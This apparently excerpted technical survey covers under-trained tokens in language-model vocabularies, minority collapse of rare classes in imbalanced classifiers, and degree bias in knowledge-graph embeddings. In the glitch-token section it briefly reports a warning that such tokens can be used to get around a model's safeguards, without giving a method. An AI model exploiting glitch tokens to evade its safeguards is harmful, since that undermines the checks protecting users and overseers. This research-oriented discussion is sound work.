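Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. The number of under-trained tokens seems to depend heavily on how much the tokenizer's training text differs from the model's. GPT-NeoX has a tokenizer trained on the same text as the model, and only 10 of its tokens were under-trained. OLMo uses that tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had 178. The number also depends on the model, since the two Gemma models share a tokenizer but have very different counts.

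According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), Li and colleagues searched 182,517 tokens from seven models for dense clusters of vectors in 2024. But a cluster does not prove that its tokens are rare. The 2026 paper describes clusters of objectionable words in a small Qwen model and attributes them to strings that occurred too often.

### Where under-trained tokens come from

Some tokens are under-trained only because the training data contains too few examples of them. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens of StarCoder2, a model for programming, to a single Java file that repeats the same placeholder Latin. A model trained on text with more examples of a username or variable name would learn its token normally.

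Other tokens are inert because the tokenizer prevents them from appearing. BPE builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has a token for " TheNitromeFan", another username, and one for its fragment " TheNitrome". Whenever the full name occurs, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so more text containing the name would add almost no examples of the fragment. In the extreme case, a token is unreachable, meaning that no text produces it and its zero count is structural. Over 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models were unreachable.

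Chizhov and colleagues examined the 2% of tokens that looked most under-trained in each of three programming models. In StarCoder2, 44% of these tokens were all or part of a variable or function name. In Qwen2.5 Coder, which has a much larger vocabulary, 93% were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. To keep names specific to one project out of the vocabulary, Chizhov and colleagues changed BPE to skip any merge found in too few code repositories. For Java, requiring at least 20 repositories raised the number of tokens that occurred in new code from 19,585 to 20,741. Small models trained with the modified tokenizers had far fewer under-trained tokens.

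*MUTANT* (2025) reports a similar gain from filling the last 10% of a vocabulary with tokens that span several words. Ordinary BPE would have filled those entries with increasingly rare fragments.

### What models do with them

An under-trained token has an input vector that contains almost no information, so the model can't tell which string it has read. Training has also given the token an output vector that makes the model very unlikely to produce it. A request to repeat the token therefore fails for both reasons. The output vectors of unused tokens have converged, correctly, because none of these tokens ever comes next in the training text.

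Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o replaced many of these strings with invented ones and then failed to distinguish the two, or repeated text endlessly. GPT-4o has a different vocabulary with its own under-trained tokens, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Land and Bartolo warn that people can use such tokens to get around a model's safeguards.

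In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies and found that recent models still fail on many of them. Qwen3.8-27B failed on 16,884 of 248,320 tokens, or 6.8%, and Gemma 4 31B failed on 21,740 of 262,144, or 8.3%. These rates don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because Tang and colleagues counted a failure whenever a single answer didn't match the token exactly, while Land and Bartolo counted a token only if its probability stayed below 1% across several prompts.

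In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced each failing token with a sequence of well-trained tokens that spells the same string, which is possible because most strings can be tokenized in more than one way. The replacement fixed, on average, 82% of the tokens that models had failed to repeat. For example, one model mistook "fortawesome", a single token, for a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library when the text read "fort awesome". In most cases, then, the model can handle the string and fails only when it is encoded as that one token.

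The replacement has to be local. When the researchers instead deleted the rules that produce failing tokens, Qwen3.8-27B could no longer handle "Infrastructure", because the tokenizer builds that word from the under-trained fragment "rastructure". The deletion broke more tokens than it fixed, raising the share that failed at least one of three tests (repeating, spelling and counting characters) from 11.9% to 12.7%.

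There is less evidence on the newest closed models because nobody outside the companies can inspect their weights. Tang and colleagues cite a post about Claude Opus 5, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, but it concerns strange replies to the ordinary words "see the below". Its author thinks the model was continuing the prompt as if it were unfinished, an explanation that doesn't involve rare tokens.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the company's open models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which extends that of GPT-4o. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the models' public weights to infer what text OpenAI trains on. A reader objected that the length of a token's vector depends on much besides the token's frequency. A short vector suggests a rare token only if the developers applied weight decay to the input vectors and kept them separate from the output vectors.

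## Rare classes that merge in trained classifiers

Rare tokens gather in one region of a language model's output layer, but the large number of tokens makes it hard to calculate when two will merge. Image classifiers have the same kind of output layer but often only ten classes, and theorists have worked out when their rare classes become indistinguishable.

### Neural collapse

A classifier turns each image into a vector, called its feature. The last layer holds one classifier vector per class and uses these vectors to compute class scores and probabilities from the feature, as a language model does for tokens. Training usually reaches zero errors on the training images while the loss is still falling, because raising the probability of the correct class lowers the loss even when the image is already classified correctly.

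In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern they named neural collapse, which appears when training continues long past that point on balanced data, where every class has the same number of examples. The features of all images in a class converge on the class average. Measured from their common center, the class averages become equally long, and the angles between them become equal and as large as possible. Each classifier vector lines up with its own class average, so the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

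With *K* classes, the cosine between any two of these directions is −1/(*K* − 1), so three classes end up 120° apart and ten about 96.4° apart. Only examples within the same class merge, and the classes stay as distinct as possible.

Networks in ordinary use may not get this far. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) measured the angles between classifier vectors in VGG19, a publicly released network trained on the 1,000 unequal classes of the ImageNet photo collection. The angles ranged from 43° to 103°, whereas equal spacing would put every pair about 90° apart.

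### The Layer-Peeled Model

Nobody can solve the equations for a whole deep network, so Fang and colleagues kept only its top layer. Their Layer-Peeled Model treats every feature as a free variable, as if the lower layers could produce any feature for any image. It chooses the classifier vectors *w*ₖ and the features *h*ₖᵢ (for image *i* of class *k*) to

minimize (1/*N*) Σₖ Σᵢ −log *p*ₖ(*h*ₖᵢ)

subject to (1/*K*) Σₖ ‖*w*ₖ‖² ≤ *E*₁ and (1/*K*) Σₖ (1/*n*ₖ) Σᵢ ‖*h*ₖᵢ‖² ≤ *E*₂

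Here *p*ₖ is the softmax probability of the correct class, *n*ₖ is the number of images in class *k*, and *N* is the total number of images. The two limits restrict the squared lengths of the vectors and stand in for weight decay. Without them, the loss could keep falling as the vectors grew.

Fang and colleagues proved that, for balanced classes, every optimal solution of their model has the geometry of neural collapse. The model does not include what the images look like, so it cannot represent that shirts are harder to tell from coats than from shoes.

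### Minority collapse

Now suppose that there are *A* common classes with *n* images each and *B* rare classes with *m* images each, and call *n*/*m* the imbalance ratio *R*. The theorem assumes cross-entropy loss, features with at least *K* dimensions, and fixed *A* and *B*. As *R* goes to infinity, any optimal solution then satisfies

*w*ⱼ − *w*ₖ → 0 for every two rare classes *j* and *k*

As the ratio of examples per common class to examples per rare class grows without bound, the rare classes' classifier vectors become identical. Fang and colleagues call this merging minority collapse. Their theorem covers only the limit, but in their numerical solutions the vectors merged completely at a finite ratio. Tighter limits on the size of the model's weights and features lowered that ratio. Above it, the network gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the image.

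The cause is a mismatch between the loss and the budgets. The loss counts every image equally, while the budgets count every class equally, so a long vector costs as much for a rare class as for a common one but helps far fewer images. The rare classes' share of the classifier budget splits into two parts:

Σ‖*w*ₖ‖² = *B*‖*w̄*‖² + Σ‖*w*ₖ − *w̄*‖²

where *w̄* is the average of their vectors. The first part can move the rare classes as a group away from the common ones, which also helps to classify common images. The second part separates the rare classes from one another, which helps only rare images. With three common classes, seven rare ones and a ratio of 1,000, rare images make up 0.23% of the data. The loss falls further if nearly all of the second part goes to the common classes instead.

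Longer training resolved the confusion between rare classes in the small classifier described earlier, but it would not undo this merger, because past the threshold for minority collapse the merged vectors are the optimum that training approaches.

### Merging in real networks

Fang and colleagues tested the prediction with VGG and ResNet, two standard types of image network, on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They kept all the training images in three, five or seven of each dataset's ten classes (6,000 per class in FashionMNIST and 5,000 in CIFAR10) and removed images from the other classes to reach the chosen ratio.

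The average cosine between the rare classes' vectors rose to 1 once the ratio of common to rare class sizes was high enough. For VGG13 on CIFAR10, the model predicted the merging point accurately, although the researchers had set its budgets to match the trained networks. Stronger weight decay made the classes merge at a lower ratio. In ResNet18 with seven common classes, the rare classes did not merge until the ratio reached about 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which left two images per rare class, and about 5,000 on CIFAR10, which left one. Real datasets are often less extreme. The common classes in Places2, a collection of scene photographs, are about eight times as large as the rare ones, though the ratio can exceed 100 in OntoNotes, a dataset for labeling parts of speech.

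Average accuracy barely reflects the merger. With three common classes and a ratio of 1,000, VGG13 still classified 99.80% of its CIFAR10 training images correctly. It made about 30 mistakes in 15,035 images, of which only 35 came from rare classes. The network would get 30 of those 35 wrong if it gave them all the label of a single rare class.

Accuracy on new images fell well before the classes merged. At a ratio of 100, the same network classified every training image correctly, so its rare classes were still distinct. Yet its test accuracy over all ten classes was 30.87%, compared with 28.31% for a network that had seen no rare images. If both networks were equally accurate on the common classes, the 50 training images per rare class raised accuracy on those classes to only about 4%. Much of the harm therefore comes from having too few examples to generalize from, and separating the vectors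 would not fix it.

In another comparison, each rare class always had five or six images, while each common class had either the same number or 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes was worse with the extra common images, in some cases below 10%, because the networks labeled many rare images as common classes.

### An exact threshold

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the finite threshold that the theorem had left open. They replaced the budgets with penalties on squared length, of strength *λ*₁ for classifier vectors and *λ*₂ for features. With *λ* = √(*λ*₁*λ*₂), the rare classes merge when

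*λ* > √*m* / *N*, or equivalently *R* > (1/*A*) × [1/(*λ*√*m*) − *B*]

A table with a row for each class and a column for each training image helps explain the formula. In this table, a pattern that separates one rare class from another has a singular value of √*m*. Adding a little of this pattern to the network's scores lowers the average loss at a rate of √*m*/*N*, but raises the penalties at a rate of *λ*. If *λ* is larger than √*m*/*N*, separating the classes raises the penalties more than it lowers the loss. Low-rank approximation also drops weak patterns, but its cut-off is set by a number of dimensions instead of a penalty.

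With 100 images per rare class, *λ* = 0.005 and five classes of each kind, the formula predicts a merger when the common classes reach 300 images each, a ratio of three. With three common classes and seven rare ones, it predicts 433 images. Experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR10 confirmed both numbers. The ratios are so low because the penalty was strong. Hong and Ling also penalized the features directly, which ordinary training does not do, so these numbers don't apply to networks trained in the usual way.

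The theory was less accurate about a second threshold, *λ* > √*n*/*N*, beyond which the common classes merge as well. In the first experiment it predicted that they would merge at 1,392 images per common class, but they merged with fewer. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives thresholds for each class in a related model and recommends weaker regularization to avoid this complete collapse.

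Whether rare classes merge therefore depends on more than the imbalance ratio. With five common classes of 200 images each, five rare classes of 100 each, and *λ* = 0.005, the threshold is 0.0067, so the rare classes stay separate. Doubling the number of images in every class keeps the ratio at two but lowers the threshold to 0.0047, so the rare classes merge. Hong and Ling proved that more data has the opposite effect if *λ* starts below the threshold and shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. All the angles then become equal again, but slowly, with an error that falls like 1/log *N*. More data of the same kind would leave an inert category's ratio unchanged, so whether the category stayed distinct would depend on how the developer adjusted the penalty.

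Rare classes also merge under other losses, though the geometry differs. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyzes squared error, under which larger classes get longer classifier vectors and shorter features. Past the same threshold, the rare classes' vectors shrink to exactly zero, like those of items E and F in the six-item table. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes others apart. The proof covers one common class and several equally rare ones.

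### Oversampling and reweighting

Oversampling repeats each rare image *w* times during training. In the Layer-Peeled Model, this has the same effect as having *w* times as many rare images, so setting *w* equal to the imbalance ratio restores equal angles. Fang and colleagues tried oversampling rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on FashionMNIST with an imbalance ratio of 1,000. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The figures for common classes are calculated from the published overall and rare-class accuracies, since every class has the same number of test images.

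| Network | Common classes | Rare, without oversampling | Rare, with | Common, without | Common, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3 | 41.1 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3 | 57.2 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0 | 30.5 | 91.4 | 91.7 |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 30.7 | 37.9 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 34.3 | 53.5 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| ResNet18 | 7 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 92.1 | 92.4 |

These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best rate by its test accuracy. The gains for ResNet18 are also less certain than those for VGG11. With three common classes, the paper gives two overall accuracies for ResNet18 without oversampling, 50.88% and 45.51%, a difference as large as the overall gain from oversampling.

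An oversampling rate of 1,000 was never the best, even though it makes the classes equal in the model. Copying six pictures a thousand times adds no information about their class.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each rare image by *w* instead of repeating the image. The objective is the same, but training is less stable because each rare image causes one very large step instead of many ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues calculate that when the rate is close to the imbalance ratio, the mean squared size of the updates is roughly *w* times as large as with oversampling.

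Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, proved that weighting each image by 1/*n*ₖ restores full neural collapse at any ratio, provided every class has at least one example. Their model fixes the length of every vector at 1, so rare classes can't end up with shorter vectors than common ones. They tested the weights on a version of CIFAR10 with a ratio of 100, using a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. Without the weights, the cosines between classes in ResNet18 ranged from about −0.3 for the most common classes to 0.1 for the rarest. The weights brought them all close to the ideal −0.111. However, the oversampling results showed that equal angles on the training images do not guarantee accuracy on new ones.

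Reweighting cannot help a class that has no examples. Li and colleagues proved that the classifier vectors of such classes coincide and point directly away from the average feature. Near the end of training, the average feature shrinks toward zero, so a slight disturbance can change its direction. The data therefore barely determine where the empty classes' shared vector points.

Spacing all classes equally leaves less room between the common ones. Three common classes can be 120° apart if the rare ones are ignored, but only 96.4° apart if all ten classes are equally spaced. In the table, accuracy on the common classes changed by only −0.03 to +0.33 percentage points. However, the test set was balanced. If it had the same class proportions as the training set, with three common classes, a loss of 0.06 points on those classes would cancel the effect of VGG11's 25.8-point gain on the rare ones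 on overall accuracy.

### Does the result apply to tokens?

A language model is also a classifier, with one class per token, but Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that it meets none of the usual conditions for neural collapse. Their training data, a set of simple stories, contains 29,233 different tokens, while their models have at most 1,024 dimensions. Each token has about 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. The same context can also precede different tokens. For instance, more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three-quarters of them. Finally, developers usually stop training long before the loss approaches zero.

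Wu and Papyan found partial collapse in 230 small language models, and it increased with model size and training. The hidden states that precede a given token became more alike. The average states for different tokens became more evenly spread by one measure but less evenly spread by another. The second result suggests that the remaining overlap is concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. Both measures average over the vocabulary, so they don't show whether the overlapping tokens are rare.

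Full collapse would destroy information a language model needs. Two contexts can lead to the same next token but differ in what else could have come next, and the hidden state has to represent those alternatives. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) found that in 13 of 14 models, 79% to 91% of the variation in hidden states was between contexts with the same next token.

Abrahao also found that weight decay affects categories of tokens differently from image classes. The decay applies to every token's vector, so the penalty on a category's average vector is proportional to the number of different tokens in the category. In a simplified model with two categories, the one with fewer tokens gets the longer average vector, and token frequency has only a secondary effect. A category of a few seldom-used words would then keep a long vector, whereas a rare image class tends to lose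 length. The measurements match this ordering, but they exclude the rarest tokens, those that occurred fewer than 50 times in the sample.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory ignores how often a token follows a context, which is another reason to expect a difference. It assumes that the penalty *λ* shrinks to zero. This fits Hong and Ling's formula, because *λ* then eventually falls below √*m*/*N* for any class that has an example. Real language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens and a penalty above zero, so neither result can predict which of their tokens will merge. Yu and colleagues' gating experiments are more direct evidence about rare tokens.

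## Entities with few links in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database of facts of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Europe, has country, Germany). Each fact links two entities, its subject and its object, and an entity's degree is the number of links it has. Most knowledge graphs leave out many true facts, so researchers train models to predict the missing ones, a task called link prediction. Given an incomplete fact such as (Europe, has country, ?), the model ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The model is in effect a classifier with one class per entity, and most of its classes have few examples.

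### How TransE places an entity

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE, one of the simplest embedding models for link prediction. It gives every entity and every relation a vector and treats a relation as a step from one entity to another. If the fact (*h*, *r*, *t*) is true, then *h* + *r* should be close to *t*. The score of a fact is the negative of the remaining distance:

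*f*(*h*, *r*, *t*) = −‖*h* + *r* − *t*‖

To complete (Europe, has country, ?), the model adds the vectors for "Europe" and "has country" and ranks all entities by their distance from the sum.

The graph contains only facts that someone recorded as true, so training has to make up false ones for contrast. Bordes and colleagues replace the subject or the object of a true fact with a random entity. This is called negative sampling, and word2vec's randomly drawn words serve the same purpose. The loss for a true fact and its false counterpart is

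max(0, *γ* + *d*(true) − *d*(false))

where *d* is the distance for each fact and *γ* is a margin. With a margin of 1, a true distance of 0.3 and a false distance of 1.1 give a loss of 0.2. Gradient descent then pulls the true object toward *h* + *r* and pushes the false one away. If the false distance were 1.5, the loss would be zero and nothing would move. TransE also keeps rescaling the entity vectors to length 1, so none of them can grow without limit, as krypton's may have done in SkipAtom.

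FB15k-237, a common benchmark of general facts, has 272,115 training facts and 14,541 entities. Suppose that training draws ten random false objects for each fact (the original TransE made one false fact per true one). Each entity then serves as a false object about

272,115 × 10 / 14,541 ≈ 187

times per pass through the data, regardless of its degree. The average entity is the true object of about 19 facts, but an entity whose only link has it as the object is pulled into place just once. That one pull can be up to ten times as strong as a push, because training compares the true fact with all ten false ones. Even so, the pushes outweigh it by up to 19 to one. An entity that is the object of 1,000 facts gets 1,000 pulls and the same 187 pushes.

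Many of the pushes have no effect because the false object is already far enough away. A single link can therefore place an entity if the data determine *h* and *r* well. But any other entity with the same single link has the same best position, so the graph gives no basis for telling the two apart.

Training only pushes an entity with no links away from the positions the model predicts for other entities. Because it also starts at a random point, its final position is undetermined. More often, such an entity is excluded, because a model like TransE stores vectors only for the entities listed when training begins. Daza, Alivanistos and colleagues (2023) point out in *BioBLP* that an entity added to the graph later has no vector, so the model can't predict any of its links.

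The way training draws false answers also affects how high common entities score. Word2vec draws common words more often than rare ones, so it also pushes them away more often. For a model with word2vec's type of loss, the best score for an answer *t* is

log P(*t* | *h*, *r*) − log(*k* × *q*(*t*))

where *k* is the number of false answers per fact and *q*(*t*) is the probability of drawing *t* as one of them. If *q*(*t*) equals the entity's overall frequency, the score is the PMI between question and answer minus log *k*, as Levy and Goldberg showed for words. If every entity is equally likely, the second term is a constant and the score still favors common entities. TransE has a different loss, but it gives a common entity more pulls without giving it more pushes, which should have a similar effect.

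### Which links help

In *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested which kind of degree predicts errors in two later models, ConvE and TuckER. The degree of the correct answer mattered much more than that of the entity in the question. They then split the training facts that have the answer as their object by whether they share the question's relation. When the number of facts with the same relation stayed roughly constant, the number with other relations made little difference. So many facts about Germany's borders and athletes may do little to help a model complete (Europe, has country, ?) with Germany.

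The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks as mean reciprocal rank (MRR), in percent. MRR is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so a correct answer counts as 1 in first place and 0.1 in tenth.

| Training facts with the same relation and answer | FB15k-237, ConvE | FB15k-237, TuckER | NELL-995, ConvE | CoDEx-M, ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 10.41 | 35.37 | 8.38 |
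| 1 to 9 | 12.35 | 14.65 | 57.16 | 7.97 |
| 10 to 49 | 34.95 | 38.49 | 65.99 | 34.64 |
| 50 or more | 70.97 | 71.39 | 91.90 | 65.29 |

Entities in the first row have links, but none of those links uses the relation in question. The high scores in the last row may partly reflect guessing common answers. If half the people in a graph are American, a model that always ranks the United States first will complete half the nationality facts correctly without learning anything about the people.

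Jiang and Chen (2025), in *A Mechanistic Study on the Impact of Entity Degree Distribution*, examined the vectors directly. For each entity, they found the entities that share the most neighbors and relations with it and those that share the fewest. They then calculated

*Q* = 1 − (distance to the similar entities / distance to the dissimilar ones)

The average *Q* was 0.535 for high-degree entities and 0.166 for low-degree ones. Similar entities were about half as far from a high-degree entity as dissimilar ones were, but more than four-fifths as far from a low-degree one. This fits the idea that entities with few links get poor vectors. However, an entity with two neighbors may have no close counterpart in the graph, which would lower *Q* even if its vector were as good as the data allow.

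### Making up extra facts

Oversampling, which improved accuracy on rare image classes, helps little here. On FB15k-237, it raised ConvE's score for answers with one to nine matching facts only from 12.35 to 12.45, and lowered the overall score from 33.04 to 30.45. Giving rare combinations more weight in the loss reduced the score for those answers to 9.89. One likely difficulty, described by Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021) in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, is that a fact may link a rare entity to a common one, so it is unclear how much weight the fact should get.

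Shomer and colleagues' remedy, KG-Mixup, creates synthetic facts. When a combination of relation and object occurs in fewer than about five training facts, the method mixes each of those facts with other facts that have the same object. From (Europe, has country, Germany) and (Belgium, borders, Germany), it makes a fact whose subject is a weighted average of the vectors for Europe and Belgium, whose relation is a weighted average of those for "has country" and "borders", and whose object is still Germany. The weights are random, and the method usually makes five synthetic facts for each original one.

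KG-Mixup raised the score for answers with one to nine matching facts from 12.35 to 13.92 with ConvE and from 14.65 to 15.61 with TuckER. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the relative gains were 9.8% for ConvE and 5.3% for TuckER, and scores for the most common answers changed by only about 1%. The gains are statistically significant but small compared with the gap between rare and common answers, since ConvE still scored 70.72 on the most common ones.

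Shomer and colleagues show that KG-Mixup's synthetic facts act approximately like repeated copies of the original fact, plus two terms that draw together the subjects and relations of facts with the same object. The method thus spreads information that the graph already contains. If an entity has only one link, KG-Mixup has no second fact to mix in and can only repeat the first.

### Hubs in biomedical graphs

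Researchers use biomedical knowledge graphs to look for genes that might be involved in a disease. Bonner and colleagues studied Hetionet, which combines 29 public sources and has about 47,000 entities and 2.2 million links. They trained the embedding model TransE on most of the links and tested whether it could find the genes in held-out gene–disease links. Genes with more than 1,000 links had an average rank of 301, while genes with fewer than 200 had an average rank of 4,354. The correct gene was in the top ten 11.8% of the time in the first group and 1.2% in the second.

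For all 137 diseases in Hetionet, a gene's score rose with its degree, the number of links it has. Four other embedding models showed the same pattern for breast cancer. For two diseases with few links, TransE scored many high-degree genes with no recorded link to the disease above genes whose link to it was in the training data.

Well-connected genes might really be involved in more diseases, so the correlation alone does not prove that the model is wrong. Bonner and colleagues ran a second, more informative experiment on the gene TRG, which has one link, to another gene. TransE had ranked TRG as the least likely gene for both breast cancer and Fuchs endothelial dystrophy, an eye disease. They gave TRG random links with no biological meaning and retrained the model. With enough of these links, the model ranked TRG among the most likely genes for both diseases.

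UBC is at the other extreme, with 9,372 links, nearly ten times as many as any other gene in the graph. Only one of those links is to a disease, yet TransE ranked UBC among the top 100 genes for every disease. For five of those diseases, UBC ranked between 23 and 82 in this graph but between 232 and 3,329 in OpenBioLink, where five other genes have more links than it does. UBC would make a poor drug target because it helps cells break down proteins, and interfering with it would probably have many side effects.

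In *The role of graph topology* (2025), Cattaneo, Bonner and colleagues tested five models on five biomedical graphs and FB15k-237. Accuracy rose with the number of training facts that shared both the answer and the relation. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work about degree, the number of links an entity has. Cattaneo and colleagues also found lower accuracy when a question had many correct answers. A graph usually omits some of these answers, so the test may count a correct prediction as a mistake.

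### Averages over facts

Benchmarks usually average their scores over test facts, which gives an entity with 1,000 facts far more influence than an entity with two. BioKG, the graph that Daza and colleagues used, has about 106,000 proteins, drugs, diseases and other entities. The average degree in its training data is 28, but a quarter of the entities have at most two links, half have at most four, and three-quarters have at most ten. The half with the fewest links therefore accounts for at most

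(0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 4) / 27.95 ≈ 5.4%

of all the ends of links. The test asks the model to predict both ends of each fact. If test facts follow the same proportions, a model could fail on every entity in that half and still answer about 95% of the questions correctly.

The benchmark cannot test entities with a single fact, because that fact always goes into the training data. Daza and colleagues made sure that every entity appears there at least once, since TransE and similar models cannot otherwise learn a vector for it.

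A graph with more unequal degrees can produce higher scores. Jiang and Chen sampled 50 parts of a version of FB15k-237 and found a correlation of 0.64 between degree inequality and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). When they compared two such parts, the more unequal one had slightly worse vectors on average, with a *Q* of 0.375 against 0.392. They attribute the higher scores to more of the facts concerning a few well-connected entities, which are easy to predict.

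A model can also raise its score on tests of separating true pairs from random ones by learning which entities are common. In one of Daza and colleagues' tests, a classifier had to distinguish known drug–protein interactions from ten times as many random pairs. With random vectors for the drugs and proteins, it scored a true pair above a false one 72% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the best vectors learned from the graph and 50% for pure guessing. The random vectors served only as labels, like the random element vectors, and the classifier probably learned which drugs and proteins appear often in true pairs.

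Shomer and colleagues report results separately for each range of degrees, which makes the failures on rare entities visible. Bonner and colleagues mention a 2020 approach by Mohamed and colleagues that adjusts ranking scores for the popularity of entities and relations. *Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated classification performance* proposes accounting for degree when sampling test links.

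FB15k-237 also underrepresents obscure entities because it comes from FB15k, for which Bordes and colleagues kept only entities with at least 100 mentions in Freebase. This left 14,951 of Freebase's more than 80 million entities, so even the rare entities in the benchmark are fairly well known by Freebase's standards.

### A property of the world or of the record

A country normally has one capital, so even a complete graph would contain only one fact in which Paris is a country's capital. If that fact goes into the test set, the training data contain no example of Paris as the answer to a question about a country's capital. Like the low count of an inert category, this lack of examples reflects how the world is. An obscure gene, by contrast, may have few links only because few people have studied it.

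*The probability of edge existence due to node degree* (Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2024) discusses evidence that a gene's degree correlates strongly with the number of publications that mention it in networks built from many small studies, but hardly at all in a network from an experiment that screened proteins systematically. Many genes with few links in networks built from small studies are therefore probably under-studied. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* gives the contrasting examples of p53 and AKT, which have many links partly because they really are central to how cells survive.

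To find out how much degree alone can predict, Zietz and colleagues rewired networks at random. Their program picks two links, such as *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, replaces them with *a*–*d* and *c*–*b*, and repeats this many times. Every entity keeps its degree, but most of the original links disappear. The share of rewired networks in which two entities are linked estimates the probability that their degrees alone would give. For entities with degrees *u* and *v* in a network of *m* links, a good approximation is

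P = *uv* / √[(*uv*)² + (*m* − *u* − *v* + 1)²]

In a network of 10,000 links between drugs and genes, a drug with 100 links would have a 71% chance of being linked to a gene with 100 links, but only a 1% chance of being linked to a gene with one.

Predictions based only on degree, the number of links each node has, worked well for recovering links that researchers had removed from a network at random. They worked poorly for predicting the links in a systematic network from one based on the literature, or the reverse, because the same gene could have very different degrees in the two. A high score on held-out links can therefore mean that a model has learned which genes people study.

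Rewiring shows how much a model depends on degree, but not whether an entity's degree reflects its real relationships or how much it has been studied. Answering that requires a source that covers all entities equally, such as a systematic experiment. TransE's training can't separate the two explanations, just as the synthesis models couldn't for krypton and neptunium. It treats every randomly generated fact as false, including some true ones about under-studied genes.

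### What text and neighbors can add

When an entity has few links, other data may describe it better. Daza and colleagues give an example of two proteins that interact with exactly the same molecules, so a model cannot distinguish them by their links. But their amino acid sequences differ, and a model that uses the sequences could give them different vectors.

The BioBLP method replaces some of the stored vectors with vectors computed from such data. In one version, a language model trained on biomedical articles computes each disease's vector from a short description. Averaged over all test facts, this version had an MRR of 49.68, compared with 55.20 for RotatE, a model similar to TransE that uses only links. But when the answer was a disease with between one and about 20 links, the text version usually did better. Three-quarters of the diseases in BioKG have 15 links or fewer, so the model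 with the better average is usually worse in the range where most diseases fall. RotatE was consistently better for diseases with more than 100 links, probably because that many links are enough to learn a better vector than one computed from a short description.

A text encoder can also produce a vector for a disease that is not yet in the graph. Some other kinds of extra data are less useful. Versions of BioBLP that computed vectors from protein sequences and from molecular structures had average scores of 47.30 and 14.34, respectively.

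Jiang and Chen studied a method that first learns vectors from links and then trains a network to predict those vectors from text. The network's predictions were less accurate for entities with few links, and became more uneven as training went on. The overall score peaked while the error for these entities was still falling, so more training did not solve the problem. The vectors learned from links are already poor for these entities, and a network trained to reproduce them can also learn their errors.

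Text and links can work well together if the model learns from both at once. *Graph Embeddings to Empower Entity Retrieval* (Gerritse, Hasibi and de Vries, 2025) compared three kinds of entity vectors for improving search results. The best vectors came from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns from the words on Wikipedia pages and the links between them, but only after the researchers had put considerable work into correcting missing entities.

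An entity's neighbors can also supply information about it. If a drug binds to a gene and the gene is associated with a disease, this indirect path is some evidence that the drug treats the disease. Cattaneo and colleagues found that such paths improved accuracy in all six graphs and with all five models when the entities had few links of the relevant kind. An entity with no links has no neighbors to learn from, so information about it can come only from text or measurements.

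Adding more facts to the graph does not always help. PharMeBINet combines Hetionet's data with data from other databases. Cattaneo and colleagues trained four models on each graph and tested them on links that both contain. The models trained on Hetionet were consistently more accurate, even with vectors of the same length and even on relations such as "compound causes side effect", for which PharMeBINet has many more examples. The researchers suggest that facts unrelated to the task make the vectors worse. They did not report these results by degree, so some rare entities may still have benefited from the extra links.

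## How often a fact or feature must occur in a language model's training data

A language model learns many of the facts in a knowledge graph by predicting text, rather than from a list of links. For example, text about France often mentions Paris. Researchers can count how often two names occur together in the training text and then test what the model has learned about the pair.

### One linear map per relation

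TransE represents a relation as a step from one entity's vector to another's. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that language models compute some relations in nearly as simple a way. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", one of its middle layers holds a vector *s* for Miles Davis, at the last token of the name. The final layer produces another vector, *o*, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear operations lie between the two, but for some relations a single formula approximates them all:

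*o* ≈ *βWs* + *b*

Here *W* is a matrix, *b* is a vector, and *β* is a number above 1 that corrects for *W* underestimating changes in *o*. The same *W* and *b* that map Miles Davis to "trumpet" also map Cat Stevens to "guitar".

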